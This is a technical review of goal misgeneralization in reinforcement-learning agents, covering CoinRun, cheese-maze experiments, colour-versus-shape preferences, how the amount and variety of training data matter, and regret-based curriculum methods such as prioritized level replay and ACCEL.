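Training length is the easiest explanation to set aside, since both experiments used 200 million steps and longer training helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish. The learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network, was ten times higher in CoinRun. So was the entropy bonus, which rewards the network for keeping its choices somewhat random. More random movement gives an agent more chances to find a reward outside its usual place. But the bonus cannot be the whole explanation, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the higher value of 0.01 in Keys and Chests and still found a threshold of about 10%.

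The gap also looks wider than it is because the studies measured success differently. In CoinRun, 2% distinguishing levels removed only part of the failure, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the share of such levels at which agents generalize as intended. The corner maze might need less than 10% for a similar partial improvement, and CoinRun would need more than 2% to meet the stricter standard.

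Accidental pickups complicate the comparison in two opposing ways. An agent in CoinRun often touches the coin by chance, so it loses less reward by ignoring the coin, and each altered level should correct it less. But reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour the agent has tried, and an agent that keeps bumping into coins in odd places gets frequent evidence that coins give the reward. The corner-seeking mouse gets such evidence less often, because it finds displaced cheese in only about one altered maze out of ten. Nobody has separated these two effects.

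The share of altered levels may also differ from their share of training steps. In the grid games the mouse spends 128 steps in every maze, so 2% of levels means 2% of steps. In CoinRun an agent that misses the coin can run to the end of the level and wait there until time runs out. Suppose that a successful run takes 100 steps, that a failed one lasts 1,000, and that the agent fails in half of the altered levels. If 2% of levels were altered, they would then account for about 10% of the steps, which is close to the share that the mouse needed. These numbers are illustrative, because Langosco and colleagues report the share of levels but not the share of steps. Future experiments of this kind could easily log both.

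### Newer maze experiments

The 10% and 1% thresholds come from a single paper, and two maze studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence about them. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, who worked on the three grid games, also co-authored one of these studies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) followed an agent during training in a grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and on a random square in the rest. Even with this much variation, the agent did not learn to seek the cheese straight away. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top left region and collected the cheese if it could do so on the way. It went directly to the cheese only in the last phase. Its regret dropped sharply at the transitions between phases.

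In that run, the mouse therefore learned to seek the corner before it learned the intended goal, even though most of its training data contradicted the proxy. The failures at α = 1% may have occurred because the mouse reached the same corner-seeking stage, but the extra reward for pursuing the intended goal was too small to move it further.

The order of the training data may matter as well as its amount. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained copies of them to reach a different object. When given a choice between two objects, the resulting agents were still attracted to features of the original goal, even where the later training had not rewarded those features. Domain randomization keeps α constant throughout training,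 so the thresholds in the grid games apply to altered levels that were present from start to finish. A designer who discovers the proxy late and adds altered levels at the end of training may need a different share of them.

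## How a proxy's salience changes the amount of data needed

The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish comes from a version in which the dish appears in six of the mouse's input grids and the cheese in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish just once, agents did better when only a small share of levels was altered. The rewards and the level generators were the same in both versions, so the required share depends partly on how easily the network can pick up the proxy.

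### Salience, simplicity and density

A proxy can be easier to learn than the intended goal because of its salience, simplicity, or density. Salience is how easily the learner picks up the feature that defines the proxy, such as the position of the dish. Simplicity depends on the policy needed to pursue the proxy. Going to the corner takes a less complex policy than going to the cheese, because the destination never changes. Density is how often the proxy event happens. In Keys and Chests, for example, the agent picks up keys more often than it earns rewards.

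Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to rely on features that are simpler or favoured by the network's inductive biases, or to be denser than the intended goal, meaning that the agent reaches them more often. They compare this with evolution, which selects for descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love. In their experiments, density can only have an indirect effect because the agent never earns a reward for the proxy itself. One possible route is the critic, which may learn that picking up a key usually comes before a reward.

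An online post from 2022, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests why training might favour simple goals. A simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a plane of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to find a solution on the plane. The post's example is CoinRun, where "go to the end of the level" seems to need fewer neurons than "pick up the coin and go to the end". This overstates the complexity of the intended goal, because touching the coin ends the episode and the agent only has to get the coin.

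The post reports no experiment, but a comment on it suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions. One of the post's examples fits this view. An agent is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left. It first learns to chop every tree it can, and later learns to chop only when more than six remain. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues followed during training also headed for the corner before it learned to seek the cheese. If agents usually learn a simple proxy first, the levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal have to replace behavior the agent has already learned.

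### Repeating the dish in the agent's input

Cheese on a Dish is well suited to testing salience alone because a policy that reaches the dish is no more complex than one that reaches the cheese, and the mouse can touch each object at most once per episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied D, the number of grids that mark the dish, from 1 upward and trained agents on different shares of altered levels.

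With one dish grid, agents trained by domain randomization were "somewhat robust" even when α was small. Adding dish grids made them significantly more likely to pursue the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not give a threshold for one grid, so we know only that it was lower than the 1% threshold for six grids.

The altered levels may not fully explain the good result at D = 1. With one grid each, the cheese and the dish are interchangeable in ordinary levels. A mouse with no preference between them would reach the cheese first in about half of the test levels, so its average return would be moderately good even if no training level had corrected its behavior. The extra grids may therefore have changed which object the mouse initially preferred, as well as the amount of data needed to change that preference.

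A very simple network shows how repetition affects the initial preference. Suppose it scores each square by multiplying every input grid by a weight and adding up the results:

score = u × cheese + (v₁ + … + v_D) × dish

In ordinary levels the cheese and the dish share a square, so training changes every weight by the same amount. If all the weights start at zero, the dish accounts for D/(D + 1) of the score, which is one half when D is 1 and about 86% when D is 6. When D is 6 and the two objects are in different squares, the dish attracts the mouse six times as strongly as the cheese.

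This calculation does not determine how many altered levels the mouse needs, because the network also unlearns the dish faster. When the mouse runs to the dish in an altered level and gets no reward, training lowers all six dish weights. The experiment was needed to find out which effect was larger, and domain randomization performed worse with more dish grids.

A mouse that goes to the dish has the same regret in a level whatever the value of D. This may be why training methods that seek out high-regret levels performed about as well, and selected distinguishing levels about as often, when there were more dish grids. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the number of grids affects how the policy responds to a distinguishing level but not whether the method detects it.

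Salience does not explain all the differences between the games. In Cheese in the Corner, the corner has no grid of its own and appears only as part of the outer wall. Yet that game needed about ten times as many altered levels as Cheese on a Dish. The corner's main advantage over the cheese is more likely its simplicity.

The repeated-dish experiment varied both salience and the share of distinguishing levels, so it measures how salience changes the share needed. Most other experiments on salience include no distinguishing levels, so they show which feature an agent follows by default but not how much data it would take to change this.

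### Colour or shape when training leaves the choice open

In a second version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line on a random square. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the colour and the shape of its training goal. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases in which it had to pass through the line to get there. The training levels were equally consistent with seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on which the designer wanted.

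The agent may often have chosen the gem because it could not see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves each square in the largest mazes 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in only about 20%.

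Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze to remove this problem. It always had 5 by 5 squares and no dead ends, and its objects were redrawn in pure colours. A training run took 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and tested it on the same 1,000 levels. They also found that an agent touched an object by accident on its way to another about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference.

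Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but could still navigate well. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. The agents that followed shape and those that followed colour differed only in their seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

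Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace these preferences to the way the agent receives colour. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green channels, so an agent can find the yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red channel can hardly detect a green line and goes to the gem, while one that relies on the green channel can't tell a green line from the yellow line in its training. The apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore have been an arbitrary choice of channel.

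The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. With plain black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a green line to a red one. These agents also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship accounted for about half of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

Another result does not fit. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because yellow and red lines look identical in that channel. About half chose the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain why.

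The seed's effect also makes it harder to measure how much data an agent needs. If some agents start out following the proxy and others do not, their average return at a small α combines agents that training has corrected with agents that never needed correcting. An experimenter could separate these groups by training each seed at α = 0 as well, though the result would still be rough because the training levels would differ between runs.

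### A preference for shape

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young found that agents usually followed shape more than colour. They trained one agent on each of 12 goals, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red and black objects, producing another 96 agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step.

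The tests put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Adding a new colour, green, and two new shapes gave 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and each of the 108 agents played 100 episodes with every pair. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but their choices were consistent. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent with the method that ranks chess players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, not counting near ties.

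Crosses had the strongest influence on what an agent pursued, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents did not always prefer shape to colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

These results probably differ from those of the yellow-line experiment for several reasons. Each square of Brown and Young's mazes is 16 by 16 pixels, so the shapes are much easier to see than a line that has shrunk to a few pixels. But visibility cannot fully explain the difference, because most agents in the 5 by 5 mazes preferred the gem to the red line even though the shapes there were clear.

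The colours also differ. Changing a yellow line to red on a dark background removes it from the green channel, and an agent that relies on that channel can no longer see it. Brown and Young used black objects as goals, so their floor cannot have been black. If it was light, red and blue crosses would both appear dark in the green channel, and an agent could follow the shape without noticing the change of colour.

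The choice of shapes also matters, as the red diamond shows. Brown and Young note that convolutional networks are known to favour shape over colour in image classification, but the networks in the yellow-line experiments were also convolutional. The kind of network therefore does not determine which feature is more salient. The size, colour and background of the objects matter too, and a designer would have to test each combination.

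### A model of how training shapes preferences

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object is a list, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros for the other eight features. The value the simulated agent gives an object is

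v = φ · Sw

The matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the maze contains a single goal, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

The simulation adjusts w to raise this probability, but a bonus of weight τ for keeping the outcome uncertain prevents the probability from reaching 1. Training stops changing w when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value of w to their agents' behaviour. The fitted τ of 0.698 implies that the agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time.

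After training on a goal φ, starting from w = 0, the value of another object φ′ is

v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ), where M = SSᵀ

The diagonal of M gives the strength of each feature. Crosses have a strength of 8.9, rings and pluses 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Most of the shapes used in training are stronger than the colours, but diamonds are weaker than red and blue.

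If an agent trains in two stages, the second starts from the values left by the first. The table shows the formula's results with Brown and Young's fitted M, on a scale where 1 is the value of a fully learned goal. The calculation starts w at zero, although the fitted starting value is slightly negative.

| Training goal | Value of a blue cross | Value of a blue diamond | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
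| Red cross | 0.63 | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

An agent trained only on the red cross would choose a blue cross over a red ring, but an agent trained on the red diamond before the red cross would choose the red ring. After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives the red cross a value of 0.42 because it is red. Training on the red cross then adds less value, and some of that value goes to red again, so the agent learns less about crosses than it would have without the earlier training.

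Brown and Young observed this pattern in their real agents. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agents came to value the shared feature more and the new feature much less. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds after the second stage. These results suggest that once an agent has learned a salient proxy, it will learn little about the intended goal from further levels in which the proxy still works.

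The model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in about 88% of the tests that were not close to a tie. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, with 87%. Order clearly affects some preferences but accounts for little of the overall variation. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. The seed mattered a lot in the yellow-line maze, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than the result for any single agent.

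### Distractors as distinguishing data

Brown and Young trained another 190 agents in which at least one stage of training included a distractor, an object that earns no reward. Every step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so an agent that visits the distractor before the goal earns less. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, an agent that heads for red things will sometimes do this. Mazes like these are distinguishing levels for the proxy goal "go to red things".

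The model shows how a distractor changes what the agent learns. Let P(goal), P(distractor) and P(neither) be the probabilities of the three possible outcomes in a maze. Leaving out a factor that they all share, the gradient that Brown and Young derive pushes on each feature as follows:

| Feature | Push on its value | Push when all three outcomes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Cross (goal only) | 1 − P(goal) | 2/3 |
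| Red (goal and distractor) | 1 − P(goal) − P(distractor) = P(neither) | 1/3 |
| Ring (distractor only) | −P(distractor) | −1/3 |

Without a distractor, red and cross would get the same push, and their salience would decide which mattered more to the agent. With a red distractor, the push on red shrinks as the agent gets better at reaching either object, because P(neither) falls. The push on cross remains as long as the agent sometimes goes to the ring. A distractor that shares the salient feature can therefore stop the agent from relying on that feature, whereas a blue ring would not penalize an agent for seeking red things.

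Brown and Young mainly used the agents trained with distractors to test the model. They fitted it only to the agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the preferences of the others. The average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choices, was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for random guessing and 0.151 for the model when fitted to all the agents. The effects learned from mazes without a distractor therefore carried over to mazes with one.

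This test does not measure how much distinguishing data a salient feature requires, because each stage of training had a distractor in every maze or in none. Brown and Young's averages for the strength of each feature also cover only the agents without distractors. Their maze would suit an experiment that varied the share of mazes with a red distractor, first with a cross as the goal and then with a diamond. In the fitted model, red is stronger than a diamond and weaker than a cross, so agents should need a larger share of these mazes when the goal is a diamond.

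## More levels versus more varied goal placement

Designers can diversify training data by generating more levels or by varying where the goal appears in them. More levels teach the agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but only varied goal placement reduces the agent's reward for pursuing a proxy goal such as "go to the end of the level".

### How many levels an agent needs to play a new one

Researchers measured the effect of level count before anyone had demonstrated goal misgeneralization. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent must practise on before it can play unfamiliar ones. Agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply from which an agent met about 2 million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with only 100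 levels must have played each one roughly 20,000 times.

They then compared success on the training levels with success on new levels from the same generator. These are their averages over five seeds for the IMPALA network, the design on which Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later based theirs:

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Gap in percentage points |
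|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | None |

A success rate of 67% on new levels is worse than it looks, because even an agent trained without being able to see the screen earned half of the maximum reward on a later version of CoinRun (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*).

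The number of levels needed depends on the network and the game. With a simpler network of three convolutional layers, the gap in CoinRun was still about 12 points at 4,000 levels and 2 points at 16,000. In a maze game where the agent saw only the 9 by 9 area around it, success on new mazes was 68% after training on 1,000 mazes and 93% after 32,000, and the gap closed fully only at 128,000. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a web post about the same work, lists the relationship between a game's complexity and the number of levels it requires as a topic for future research.

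The 2019 paper introduced Procgen and repeated the experiment on its 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In a more extreme test, every episode started at the same level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next in a fixed sequence. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing of general use.

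Other changes to training can partly make up for a shortage of levels. In the 2018 experiments, agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels did better on new levels when training included a penalty on large network weights, random patches covering parts of the image, or more randomness in the agent's actions, though none of these changes moved the coin.

### Why extra levels leave the goal undetermined

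The coin was at the far right of every CoinRun level above, in both training and testing, so an agent that ran to the end would have scored as well as one that looked for coins. Comparing training levels with new ones therefore measures only overfitting, which is what Cobbe and colleagues wanted to measure. Procgen's Ninja has the same ambiguity because its only reward is a mushroom at the end of the level.

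Training on more levels improves an agent's skill because memorizing the levels becomes harder as their number grows. A network can store a sequence of moves for each of 100 levels. With thousands of levels, a rule such as "jump when there is a saw ahead" is easier to learn than thousands of separate sequences, and it also works in levels the agent has never seen.

The same layout provides no test of the goal if the coin is always at the end. Suppose an observer had to work out from the rewards alone whether the designer wanted the agent to get the coin or to reach the end. After N levels,

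odds of "coin" over "end" = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_N

where Lᵢ is how much better "get the coin" predicts the rewards in level i than "reach the end" does. If the coin is at the end of level i, both predict the same reward and Lᵢ is 1. The odds after 100,000 such levels are therefore the prior odds. A reinforcement learning agent does not carry out this calculation, and its inductive biases take the place of the prior, but extra levels of this kind cannot correct those biases.

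In two sets of experiments, training on many levels did not prevent goal misgeneralization when the goal's placement stayed the same. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as agents had needed to close the generalization gap in Procgen, but their agents still ran past the coin. Agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on a constant supply of new mazes still went to the corner when the cheese had always been there in training.

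### Few or many levels, fixed or varied goals

Combining the two kinds of diversity gives four training sets for CoinRun. The designer can use 100 levels or 100,000, and put the coin at the end of every level or at a random spot in each one. The test always uses new levels with the coin at a random spot.

| Training levels | Coin in training | Expected failure in the test | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
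| 100 | Always at the end | Capability failure: the agent often dies or gets stuck | Cobbe and colleagues: 67% success on new levels, with the coin still at the end |
| 100,000 | Always at the end | Goal misgeneralization: the agent runs past the coin | Langosco and colleagues: agents generally ignored the moved coin |
| 100 | Random spot | Capability failure: the agent has memorized where each coin lies | Cobbe and colleagues: score of 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels, in a variant of the game |
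| 100,000 | Random spot | Little or none | Cobbe and colleagues: score of 15.2 on both with 409,600 levels, in the same variant |

Only the second row rests on a direct measurement. For the first row, none of the papers cited here moved the coin when testing an agent trained on so few levels. The last two rows come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins scattered at random over larger levels. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting all of them earns another 9. Agents trained on it for 2 billion steps, and the gap had almost closed at 6,400 levels. The score does not show why an agent failed, so attributing the 2.2 to a lack of skill is an inference.

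The training scores in that game also suggest when agents switch from memorizing levels to learning general skills. The scores fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. Agents trained on 1,600 levels apparently had too many to memorize and too few to learn general skills well. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to the mix of easy and hard levels in a large set, which acts as a curriculum.

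The third row shows that varied placement can fail to teach the goal when there are few levels. The coin's position varies across the 100 levels but never changes within a level. An agent can learn to recognize each level from its scenery and make the moves that lead to the coin's spot without learning that coins matter.

A small share of altered levels makes this problem worse. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, a set of 100 has only two such levels. An agent could memorize those two and run to the end in the other 98, earning full reward throughout training. Moving the coin in 2% of levels corrected most of the failure in CoinRun, but the training set there was very large, and the same share of a small set might achieve nothing. The same question of whether count or share matters comes up for minority groups in supervised learning.

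### How better skill can produce the wrong goal

When the coin is always at the end, adding levels can turn a capability failure into goal misgeneralization. The success rates in CoinRun allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Let q be the chance that an agent gets to the end of a new level, and p the chance that a randomly placed coin happens to lie on its route. If the agent takes no notice of the coin, the chance that it reaches the end without the coin is

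q × (1 − p)

Cobbe and colleagues tested agents with the coin at the end of the level, so q is the success rate they measured, which was 0.67 with 100 training levels and 0.98 with 16,000. Suppose p is one half.

| Training levels | Dies or gets stuck | Reaches the end without the coin | Reaches the end with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 16,000 | 2% | 49% | 49% |

The extra levels remove nearly all of the capability failures and raise the rate of goal misgeneralization by about half. These numbers are only illustrative, since an agent trained on 100 levels may follow memorized moves rather than head for the end, and may touch some coins before it dies. Goal misgeneralization still rises whatever the exact value of p, as long as the agent sometimes misses the coin.

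In CoinRun this change does no harm, because dying and waiting at the end of the level both earn nothing, and the more skilful agent picks up more coins by accident. It could do harm in settings where a competent agent can cause damage that an incompetent one cannot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite an argument by Ngo and colleagues that techniques which make capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could make outcomes worse, since the system would pursue the wrong goal more capably. Generating more levels with the goal in a fixed place is a simple example of such a technique.

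### Training only on distinguishing levels

Training only on distinguishing levels corrected the goal in the two cheese games, but in Keys and Chests the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained only on key-rich levels did poorly on chest-rich ones. A shortage of levels was not the cause, because a run of 400 million steps contains about 3.1 million mazes.

The difference lies in what the altered generators vary. In the cheese games, the altered generator can place the cheese in the corner or on the dish, so it sometimes produces an ordinary maze by chance. In Keys and Chests, the altered generator replaces one fixed ratio of keys to chests with another, so the ratio varies no more across its levels than across the ordinary ones.

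Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not describe what these agents did in the chest-rich levels. The agents may have learned a new proxy goal. When a maze holds 10 keys, a mouse looking for chests will often come across a key on the way, so it may never learn to search for one. In an ordinary maze, the same mouse would reach many chests without a key and open few of them. The agents may also have become less competent in an unfamiliar kind of maze. A generator that chose the numbers of keys and chests independently would avoid both fixed ratios, but the experiments did not include one.

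### Varying both factors

None of the papers cited here varies the number of levels and the placement of the goal together in a controlled way. Cobbe et al. varied the number of levels within each game but kept the game's rule for placing coins. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. varied the placement of the goal but do not report varying the number of levels.

An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two. They extended domain randomization training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with several shares of altered levels. Longer runs also included more new mazes, about 11.7 million in the longest. With 0.1% of levels altered, agents still pursued the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued.

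By the end of the longest run, such an agent had met about 11,700 altered mazes. That is close to the roughly 16,000 an agent meets in 200 million steps at a share of 1%, which was also enough in this game. The total number of distinguishing levels may therefore matter as well as their share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest instead that longer training brings the policy closer to the best possible return, so that even a small loss from pursuing the proxy goal matters. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the number of mazes and the amount of practice grew together. At shares below 0.1%, further training brought diminishing returns.

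## Training methods that seek out distinguishing levels

Under domain randomization, the agent sees distinguishing levels only as often as they occur in the source distribution. A training program can instead measure the agent's regret in each level and return to the levels where it is highest. An agent that follows a proxy goal has high regret in distinguishing levels, so this method raises their share of the training data. In the three grid games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it often worked when the share of altered levels was too small for domain randomization to work.

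### Picking levels by regret

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner and 1% of mazes are altered. Out of 1,000 mazes, its regret is above zero only in the ten or so altered ones, so its average loss is small. But if the program sorts the mazes by regret and trains on the top ten, nearly all the training data will be distinguishing levels. The designer does not have to know that the corner is a rival goal, because the program computes regret from the intended reward alone.

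Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, framed this kind of training as a game between the agent and an adversary, the part of the program that chooses the levels. The adversary picks a distribution of levels, Λ, to make the agent's regret as high as possible, and the agent learns to make it as low as possible:

min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

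A policy that solves this problem is a minimax regret policy. Dennis and colleagues used the minimax regret objective to train agents that could cope with unfamiliar levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later applied it to goal misgeneralization.

### A guarantee for any shift within the level space

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. On any deployment distribution, the return of such a policy is within ε of the best possible, as long as the adversary could have chosen the same levels. The proof has three steps:

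1. Because the mouse sees the whole maze, one policy can have zero regret in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution the adversary could choose.
3. The deployment distribution is one of these, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε, which puts its return within ε of the best.

The proof uses neither the proxy goal nor the distinguishing share α, so the result also covers proxies nobody has thought of. Maximizing average return on a fixed distribution gives no such guarantee. By their Theorem 1, an agent within ε of the best average return can still pursue the proxy if α is no larger than ε. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01, the corner-seeking mouse counts as nearly optimal on average. Its worst-case regret is far above 0.02, because the adversary could present only mazes where the mouse misses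 the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. Other training methods might find such a policy, but it would still belong to the set of policies within ε of minimax regret. If the adversary misses the highest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens only to ε + η.

The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose. If none of them has cheese outside the top left 5 by 5 squares, the theorem does not cover a maze with cheese in the middle. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the minimax solution, which real training may not do.

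The bound is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. If a mouse reaches a fork and can't see which branch holds the cheese, any policy will sometimes choose wrongly, so some regret is unavoidable. If the unavoidable regret is 0.3 in the worst such levels and zero in the deployment levels, a minimax regret policy may still have regret of up to 0.3 + ε in deployment, because doing better there would not lower its worst-case regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that learning stalls in this situation because the adversary keeps presenting levels where regret cannot fall further, and proposed a refined objective under which learning continues.

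### Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that approximate the adversary with a stored collection of levels, called a buffer. The simpler one is prioritized level replay. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed it to replay the levels from which an agent still had most to learn. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced its original score with an estimate of regret. In the grid games it works as follows:

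1. The program draws 256 new mazes from the source distribution, lets the current policy act in them and estimates its regret in each. It does not update the policy.
2. It keeps the mazes with the highest estimates in a buffer that holds 4,096 levels, and discards the others.
3. In a replay round, it draws mazes from the buffer, favouring those with high estimates. It updates the policy on this experience and revises the estimates.

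On average there are two rounds of new mazes for each replay round. A stored estimate goes out of date as the policy changes, so a maze that the mouse used to fail may now be easy for it. The replay probability therefore has two parts:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

The probability of replaying a level has two parts, one based on the level's estimated regret and one that grows with the time since the program last used the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ, the weight on the second part, to 0.1, which leaves 90% of the weight on estimated regret.

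Step 1 throws away experience that the policy could have learned from, and Jiang and colleagues admit that this seems counterintuitive. They argue that training on the random levels as well would pull the policy back towards whatever does well on a typical random level. If a share p of the training comes from the regret-seeking part, they prove that worst-case regret at equilibrium is within

2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p)

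of the minimum. With returns between 0 and 1 and p at one third, the bound is 1.33, which is larger than any possible regret and so guarantees nothing. If all the training comes from replayed levels, p is 1 and the bound is 0.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the second method, ACCEL, which builds on prioritized level replay. After each replay round, ACCEL makes altered copies of the replayed levels, tests the policy in them and stores the copies with high estimated regret. It relies on the assumption that regret varies smoothly, so that a small change to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level.

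This assumption suits the cheese maze. In the main experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ACCEL made 12 random edits to each maze. Each edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but it could not move the cheese. If the cheese is in the middle and the mouse runs to the corner, it will still do so in most of the edited copies. One altered maze from the source can therefore produce many distinguishing levels, whereas prioritized level replay can only repeat that maze.

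Both methods take more compute than domain randomization because they also run the policy in levels they do not train on. A training run on a cheese game took about 80 minutes on one GPU, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

### Why the adversary should not minimize return

An adversary could also look for the levels in which the agent earns least, without asking how much it could have earned. The agent would then maximize its worst-case return:

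max over π of [ min over θ of V(π; θ) ]

Maximizing worst-case return can fail to penalize a mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese. The mouse gets no reward when the cheese is elsewhere, but no policy gets any reward in a maze where the cheese is sealed off. If the level space contains one such maze, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so the objective doesn't favor a cheese-seeking mouse over a corner-seeking one. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose a sealed-off maze, because the regret there is zero.

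Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by making the same replay and editing methods keep the levels with the lowest return. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes the source produced. The unsolvable share of the buffer fell to about 50% as the proportion of altered levels rose. The resulting agents failed on the altered levels and did badly even on ordinary ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect the agents trained mostly on levels where they never earned a reward and so had nothing to learn from.

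### Two ways to estimate regret

Using regret avoids this problem, but the program then needs to know the best possible return in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates:

- Max-latest regret is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level, minus the average return of its current policy there.
- Oracle-latest regret replaces the highest achieved return with the true maximum, which a separate algorithm computes.

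For a cheese maze, that algorithm finds the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. These calculations are feasible only because the games are small and the researchers know their rules exactly, so oracle-latest represents a better estimator than designers currently have.

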